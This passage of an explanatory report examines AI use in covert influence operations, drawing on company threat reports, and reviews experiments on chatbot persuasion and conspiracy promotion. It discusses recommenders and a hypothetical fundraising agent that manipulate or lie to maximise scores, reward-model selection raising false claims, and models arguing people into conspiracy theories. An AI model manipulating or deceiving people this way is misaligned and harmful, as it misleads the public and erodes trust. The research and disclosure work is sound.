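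Even a serious drawback deters a system only if the system's score reflects it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with clickbait, which raises clicks today but reduces trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning can also make slow forms of influence worthwhile, as with Bob. A fundraising agent scored over five years would have more reason to avoid a lie that donors would soon discover, but also more reason to spend a year gradually changing their beliefs.

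Designers could instead penalise influence directly. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", such as the way people's preferences would change if they saw random recommendations, and penalise a system for moving people far from them. In simulations, the penalty reduced manipulation while the system still produced engagement. The penalty would also apply to some harmless changes, and it is poorly suited to a campaign whose purpose is to change minds.

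A capable system might not need to test lies on real people. It could learn from truthful messages which subjects, tones and lengths work best, or it could try its falsehoods on simulated people. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model trained on past behaviour could predict how simulated users' preferences would respond to a new recommender almost as well as if it had known the true rules. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used AI personas to rate 2,000 false claims, partly because the researchers did not think it appropriate to show people so much persuasive falsehood. They state that the results apply to machine evaluators, not to human persuasion.

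The less reliable a system's simulations are, the more it could learn from testing a lie on real people. Better simulations would make such tests less useful, but they would not remove the reason to lie. If a simulation predicted that a story about an invented child would raise donations by 50 per cent, a system scored only on donations would still do best by sending the story, and could send it to the whole mailing list without testing it first.

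## What AI has done in documented operations

Generative AI has helped the people who run influence operations write and translate material and report on their work faster. There is much less evidence that the extra output reached more readers. The operations that spread furthest got their material into news outlets or onto accounts that already had large followings, and people did most of that work.

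Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, whose investigators, unlike earlier researchers, can see what operators ask chatbots to write. When an operator asks for a draft of a comment or a memo to a superior, the company can read the request and then search social media for the same words. Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale and now investigates misuse at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). A Chinese operation had posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites, and OpenAI could connect the two only because it saw how the operators used AI. But the company cannot see how many people read a post, so it relies on the same public counts of views, likes and followers as everyone else.

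### OpenAI's first reports

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024. It covered five operations, whose operators mostly used the company's models to write social media posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The Chinese network Spamouflage also used them to debug code and research social media activity. None of the five got above Level Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates operations from one to six by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. (OpenAI calls the levels "categories".)

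Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm, ran one of the five. Meta removed 510 fake Facebook accounts connected with Stoic and found that only about 500 accounts followed any of the firm's pages.

Nimmo said the operators had all mixed AI-written and human-written material (Michigan Public, 2024). AI helped them produce more and translate better, but it did not help with distribution, which he considered their main difficulty. An operator has to reach people in a way that seems credible, and a language model does not provide an audience or a reputation. If Nimmo is right, AI should increase output without increasing reach by much, and an operation's success should depend on which accounts and outlets carry its content.

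OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* described Storm-2035, whose operators generated website articles and comments about candidates on both sides of the 2024 US presidential race. Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the articles on social media. A Chinese operation in Latin America did get articles onto established news sites, but some ran them as sponsored content, which suggests that somebody paid for the space.

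### Operation Fish Food

The best evidence for Nimmo's argument is Operation Fish Food, a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI linked the operators to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin brand with a large following on Telegram, and thought some of them probably worked from Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish, and one made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some posts appeared on Rybar's own accounts and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

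In one case, an operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted them. The tweets' views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. The accounts had between 827 and over 600,000 followers. The same model wrote all seven tweets from the same prompt, so writing quality can hardly explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views. An operator with only a small account would need over 2,600 posts at 57 views each to match the most successful tweet. ChatGPT could easily write that many, but they would mostly reach the same few hundred people.

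This was not a controlled experiment. The tweets were worded differently, one person can account for several views, and a large following may include fake accounts. OpenAI also could not confirm how all of the AI-written material had reached the internet. But these problems probably don't explain most of such a large gap.

Rybar seems to have expected clients to pay mostly for ways to distribute content. In one prompt, the user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services into English. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual investigative news site about Africa and networks that amplify posts, as well as securing paid placements in French-language media. In another prompt, the user asked the model to edit a plan for an election interference team in Africa that would recruit local agents and organise large events. One proposed project would have cost up to $600,000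 a year. The proposals do not show that a client bought anything.

Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises two smaller Russia-linked operations that OpenAI reported at the same time. In Operation Trolling Stone, operators had ChatGPT write articles and comments in Spanish about an alleged cult leader from Russia whom the Argentine authorities had arrested. They published the articles on fake news pages and had groups of accounts post matching comments to imitate public interest. Most of their Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers, but some of the articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Level Four. In Operation No Bell, operators invented an academic and got several of his supposed commentaries onto African news websites, but their social media posts reached few people.

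### Campaigns against American data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) describes an operation that targeted the company's own industry. A group of accounts, probably from China, used prompts in simplified Chinese to request posts in English and Chinese that criticised US data centres. The users pretended to be Americans from a variety of backgrounds. The posts appeared on several platforms, but OpenAI found no evidence that they spread meaningfully to a wider audience.

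Operators of a related campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated the campaign Level One. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the claim.

OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these cases, because it depends on data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with a foreign government. It did acknowledge that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices and the local effects of construction. The campaign hardly reached anyone, so it can't explain why many Americans object to data centres.

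OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes operators who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but the operators could still have written the insults themselves or used a less restrictive model.

### A think tank made of other people's research

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. They asked for posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, mostly in English, and told the model to remove any clues that the writers were Russian. They also generated replies to real Substack users, which typically ended with a request to follow the institute's channel.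 One operator wrote German posts criticising Ukraine and the European Union for a Telegram channel called *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"), and another designed logos for a dozen such channels.

Little of the website's own text came from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article by three migration researchers was credited to an Australian professor of food science. Other material seems to have gone through ordinary machine translation. One text called Germany's three-party "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The site also published reports that attacked Western governments and a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favourably.

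The institute's list of experts included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. It also included scholars who had died before the institute was founded, and one author learned that the site was using her name only when a reporter called, according to Fortune (2026). At least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations were also listed, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

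The operation seems to have attracted little attention. Typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Level Three. It considered the institute more significant than its audience because the operators could use it again on a larger scale. That is possible, but the experts listed on its site can now say publicly that they have nothing to do with it.

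### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that used fake institutions and fake journalists. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark and rated it Level Five, higher than any operation it had previously reported.

The name comes from Mia Clark, an AI-generated persona who supposedly ran the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre publicly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operators appear to have controlled the centre. They recruited people in Latin America who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith and without knowing who employed them. Much of the centre's published work therefore seems to have been original human research.

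The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to the OpenAI passages in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals, so OpenAI concluded that the operators ran the centre. Some of their prompts produced propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

Several of the fakes drew a response. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by NBC News, describes two audio examples. In one, a Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. The denial suggests that officials were worried, but it doesn't show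 how many people believed the claim.

The operation's widest reach came from a hoax in Peru. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a report by NPR, explains how the story travelled:

1. The operators' internal reports said they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine.
2. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire and many Poles revile, because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.
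3. A Peruvian news outlet, Extra, reported that one such event had taken place.
4. A Polish report on the event followed.
5. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The operators' most important achievement was deceiving a school. Journalists and a politician then spread the story to another continent, and none of this required thousands of posts. It is unclear how much of the hoax ChatGPT wrote. NPR says AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operators' work.

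The best-known result was also partly luck. The operation was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia, but this response came from Poland. It is poor evidence that the operators could change opinion where they were trying to, though it may well have pleased the people who paid for the operation.

OpenAI found signs of a connection between Dark Clark and a Russian group known as Politology or La Compania, but did not name the organisation behind the operation. The group reportedly succeeded the influence operations of Prigozhin, who had funded the Internet Research Agency. Dark Clark's use of unwitting local staff also resembles how people linked to the agency recruited freelance journalists in 2020.

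### Bogus Bylines

Comparing the two parts of the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, provides another test of the distribution argument. In one, the operators used ChatGPT to produce batches of English and Persian comments about the US-Iran war. In the other, they invented seven American or Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the comments typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The articles spread further, with about a dozen outlets publishing or syndicating nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the comments at Level Two and the articles at Level Four, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled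 influence operations*. The same operators used the same AI on much the same subject for both, so the large difference in reach probably came from how each was distributed.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, which draws on *Washington Post* reporting, follows one article to the Port St. Joe Star, a local American newspaper. The article came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years, and the publisher did not check who the writer was because he trusted PeaceVoice. The operators gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission requirements, asked for suitable edits, and then had it write an email to the editor.

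One fake journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US news site, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior review by staff. The UK-based Middle East Monitor is a more serious case. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists, according to NBC News.

The number of people who read the articles is unknown. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but not all of them would have seen every article, and 24 Chasa says the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. Level Four means only that the Iranian articles reached real news outlets, and does not show that they persuaded or even reached a large public.

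### Evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI's cases don't help much in measuring how much AI increases output, because they seldom count what the same people produced without it. Wack, Linvill and two colleagues made that comparison for DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia, in a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. After the site adopted a language model in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI enlarged an operation without making its articles less convincing, though it doesn't show that the site gained readers.

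Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, also grew. Its operators send fabricated stories to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate, which wastes the recipients' time and may lead them to publicise the claims. The research groups Check First and Reset Tech counted 230 pieces of content from July 2023 to June 2024 (about 19 a month) and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025 (about 65 a month). They linked the increase to the use of AI tools, but their count can't separate the effect of AI from that of a bigger budget or more staff. Fakes sent this way also reach the public only if a recipient writes about them.

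In a 2025 report, Anthropic described an influence-for-hire service that gave AI a larger part in distribution. The operators used Anthropic's model, Claude, to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided whether a persona should comment on, like, share or ignore a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, although none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operators cared more about keeping the accounts active long-term than reaching a mass audience.

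This case is closer than Fish Food or Dark Clark to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, because a model made many of the small decisions that staff at the Internet Research Agency had made. People still chose the clients' aims. Low view counts are weaker evidence of failure here than for an ordinary campaign, because a persona building relationships slowly may not need a wide audience. Anthropic's figures show contact with real users but do not establish that any of them changed their minds.

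In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe a more ambitious system. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and planned to combine such data with AI personas that could adapt messages to their targets. GoLaxy disputed this account. The documents are useful evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but plans and sales material often overstate what a product can do.

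### How common AI has become

Individual cases may give a misleading impression of how often propagandists use AI. The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and detected AI in 27 per cent of them, or about 146. The true share may be higher, because analysts can miss AI-written text that reads naturally, and an operator who uses a chatbot only to write memos leaves no trace in the published material. An incident counts as involving AI whether a model produced one picture or the whole campaign.

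Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (2025) found that operators used AI to produce content cheaply, but that the results were often poor and attracted little attention. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, found fewer posts but more images in the propaganda it tracked. If that pattern is common, counting posts will not capture AI's effect, because operators may spend the time they save on making pictures and videos. They may also work less. Linvill told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark were using AI as a shortcut "in the same way that a lot of us use AI".

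### Testing the distribution argument

OpenAI's ratings broadly support Nimmo's view that distribution is the main constraint.

| Operation | How the material reached people | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | The operators' own accounts on X | Level One |
| Five operations in the May 2024 report | Mostly the operators' own accounts | Level Two at most |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Social media comments | Level Two |
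| International Burke Institute | Its own accounts, and Telegram channels with up to 20,000 followers | Low Level Three |
| Trolling Stone | Fake news pages and regional Argentine news sites | Low Level Four |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | About a dozen online publications | Level Four |
| Dark Clark | Fake leaks, a hoax on schools, news coverage and politicians' comments | Level Five |

The pattern results partly from the scale itself, which gives higher scores to operations that get into the news. Nimmo also designed the scale and made the argument, and he works for the company that produced the ratings. The view counts from Fish Food and the reactions to the Iranian comments matter more because neither depends on the scale.

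The argument also separates production from distribution too sharply, because better writing can win wider distribution when editors decide what to publish by reading it. Bogus Bylines got its articles published partly because they read well. Linvill thinks AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, and that a few years ago they would have struggled to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets. The advantage should be greatest for operators working in a foreign language, and at small publications with little time to check their contributors.

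AI agents could weaken the argument further if they learn to build their own audiences, as the Iranian agents that Frenkel and colleagues reported on may have begun to do. But one campaign with an unknown number of genuine followers is not enough to overturn the general pattern.

For now, Nimmo's point holds best as a claim about volume. None of the operations in the table spread widely just because its operators could write more posts. AI made a clearer difference when it helped operators impersonate someone an editor or newsroom would trust. OpenAI concluded that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

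### Operators with something to sell

Many of these operators seem to have been businesses. Stoic and the service in Anthropic's report worked for clients, and Rybar's operators prepared price proposals. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a commercial contractor. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that targeted Africa and the UK and seemed to be the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had already exposed it in 2024, but its operators came back. Another group used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a tool that monitors social media.

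A contractor has to persuade its client that a campaign worked, which may be easier than persuading the public. In internal reports, the Iranian operators measured their impact on social media using a calculation that OpenAI called deceptive. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in their target countries that they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. AI can therefore make influence work more profitable without making it more effective, as long as the client can't check the results.

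OpenAI learned about some of Dark Clark's activities from the operators' reports and could not corroborate all of them. The account of the Peruvian hoax is more credible because news outlets covered the school event and a politician responded. A claim that appears only in an operator's report to a superior deserves much less trust.

### What the record leaves out

The record includes only operations that were caught, and AI may have made some of them easier to catch. An operator who asks ChatGPT to write internal reports gives OpenAI's investigators an account of the whole operation, and Linvill thinks this helped expose the Russians. Someone who used AI only to translate a few posts would reveal much less. The record therefore probably overrepresents the least careful operators, who may also be among the least effective.

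Most of the detailed cases also involve American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read their users' requests and publish reports about misuse. AI companies can't see the requests of people who run an openly available model on their own computers. The agents in the *New York Times* report used Chinese open-source models, so American AI companies may be least able to observe the most automated campaigns.

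Even on commercial models, one company often sees only part of an operation. The people behind Stop News made videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic exposed that year came from the same actor as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Neither company could have found this link from its own records. A ban may do little more than move an operator to a different model.

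AI companies have conflicting reasons for publishing these reports. Publishing lets them show regulators that they police their products, and a low rating suggests that misuse of their models does little harm, but a dramatic case attracts attention and makes their investigators look effective. OpenAI published a Level Five case, which counts against the suspicion that it reports only failed operations. But it did not say how many accounts were involved in Dark Clark or Bogus Bylines, and outsiders cannot read the prompts behind its conclusions. Journalists have been able to check published articles and interview the people whose names the operators used, so there is better evidence of what appeared in public than of how much of it AI produced.

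## Whether AI-written messages change minds

Records of real operations show where propaganda spread but seldom whether anyone believed it. Experiments can measure belief more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then ask for their opinions and usually compare the answers with those of a control group that saw nothing persuasive on the subject. Sceptics expect little from AI partly because they think persuasion is difficult by any method, and these experiments test that claim.

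### Articles and short messages

An early test used GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, report a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject. Respondents said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

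| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each subject, written from better instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists, but a fluent English speaker could close the gap with a little editing. The last figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to measure how persuasive they were, and some articles will score well by luck.

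The rise from 24 to 47 per cent is also less dramatic than it looks, because few Americans have firm opinions about subjects like medical supplies in Syria, and respondents answered just after reading the claim. The researchers then told them that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the study can't show how long the effect would have lasted.

*Generative propaganda* reports a newer test with real propaganda, the DCWeekly experiment, in which AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as earlier ones. The experiment used only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a change of subject could not explain the result. Both studies support the sceptics' claim that AI does not make written propaganda much more convincing. They also support the opposing claim that an operator can get the same effect with less labour.

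### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

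According to the *Science* version of the paper, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on this scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 2.9 points more. A message by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports American experiments in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A three-point difference is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the British result is probably the better guide, at least for policy questions.

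Party loyalty makes voters' choice of candidate harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots promote one of two candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, about two months before the 2024 US election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

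The shifts were larger in the other two countries, at up to 10 points among opposition supporters. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote when asked how they would vote that day. That figure needs some care because the study mainly compared people who had talked to rival chatbots, so the gap between them combines the effects of both. In Canada, people who talked to Mark Carney's chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked to Pierre Poilievre's. Compared with their own earlier answers, support for Carney in the first group rose by only 5.0 points. In the United States, the equivalent rises were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

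The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions. The chatbots also made some supporters more likely to say they would vote. In the US, this effect was four or five points among supporters who had not already said they were certain to vote. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the overall effect lasted more than a month.

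These results weaken the sceptics' claim that hardly anything persuades voters in a general election, but they don't contradict the field experiments behind that claim. Those experiments measured what happened when campaigns contacted people who had not agreed to listen.

### AI against skilled people

Good human persuaders are a harder test for AI than written messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. A control group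 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It made them write longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. No individual person's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI average.

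The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and a team of people with prepared text might gain some of the same advantage. The researchers did not allow pasting, which kept out AI-written text but may also have slowed the humans.

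Another experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The money was real, but people may give away a bonus they have just received more easily than their own savings.

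In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, or to donate to the organisations behind them. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that changes in attitude can be unrelated to changes in behaviour, and that the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions work less well on political action. An operator who wants signatures or protesters therefore can't assume that the most convincing argument will be the best at getting people to act.

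In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

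This study supports those who see a new kind of threat, because an operator no longer has to find, train and pay skilled persuaders. It also supports the sceptics, because about 85 per cent of the effect had gone by the follow-up. A single conversation in spring would do little for a candidate the following winter, although nobody has established whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

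### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study varied several features of the models and conversations, so it can show which of them matter.

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link with size.
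- **Further training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

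The small benefit of personalisation supports the sceptics, who had concluded from older experiments with fixed messages that it adds little. However, the result on further training does not support them. A "reward model", which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator can run a model of that size on an ordinary computer, where AI companies cannot monitor its use.

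The number of factual claims a model makes explains most of these differences. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the comparison with experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in that study, the average number of claims predicted almost all the variation in persuasiveness. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot normally raised support for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts.

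It is less clear why more claims help. People may add the claims up, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to them. They may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The third explanation would be the most useful to a propagandist, because the claims would not have to be good.

### Whether false claims persuade more

The settings that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Using the reward model on openly available models made them 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with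 an average of 16 per cent.

The reward model's effect is relevant to the view that an AI system could itself become the propagandist. Nobody told the system to lie, but when it picked the replies most likely to change minds, the share of false claims went up, as one would expect from the argument about social-impact objectives. The increase was small, though, and it doesn't show that the system treated any of the claims as false.

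This doesn't prove that the false claims made the messages more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. To separate the two explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found, across all their conditions, that inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

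The 2026 study reached a similar result. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The evidence therefore suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), they warned that such uneven errors can appear even when the models are explicitly told to stay truthful.

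### Talking people into conspiracy theories

On most policy questions, a persuader can find true facts for either side. Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether lying helps, because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

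| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

GPT-4o could talk people into a conspiracy theory about as well as out of one, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People talked into a theory rated the model's arguments as stronger than people talked out of one did, and their trust in AI rose more. This supports the view that the main damage is to shared sources of information, since a chatbot can gain its users' trust while misinforming them.

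Telling the model to be accurate cut its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and barely changed its effect when debunking one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model refused or ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard model's. Freedom to lie therefore seems to help when the conclusion is false, even if false claims are on average no more persuasive than true ones, because an invented confession supports a conspiracy theory more than any true fact about it is likely to.

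In the GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims that models made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. The models misled by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion, so fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find little to correct.

The researchers also tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, although 41 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, but this is further evidence that making more false claims does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build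 a capable model that resists such requests, although an operator could switch to a different model.

Two findings favour the sceptics. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. However, the correction came immediately, which is seldom possible outside an experiment, and it prevented the researchers from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The other finding comes from a test with mock social media posts. The share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against the theory, but no model produced a statistically significant increase by arguing for it. An operation that needs real people to repeat its message may therefore gain less from private persuasion than the changes in belief suggest.

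### From the laboratory to the field

Nearly all of these effects come from people who agreed to take part for pay. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants earned about £12 an hour, and half of the policy conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A stranger who starts a political argument online can't expect that much attention. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, so they may have found the conversations interesting, but they had already sat down to do a survey.

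Knowing that the source is an AI probably matters less. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still worked. The title of a 2026 paper by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues states its finding: *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. But such a label does not identify who is paying for the message, and "written by AI" may put people off less than "written for a foreign intelligence service".

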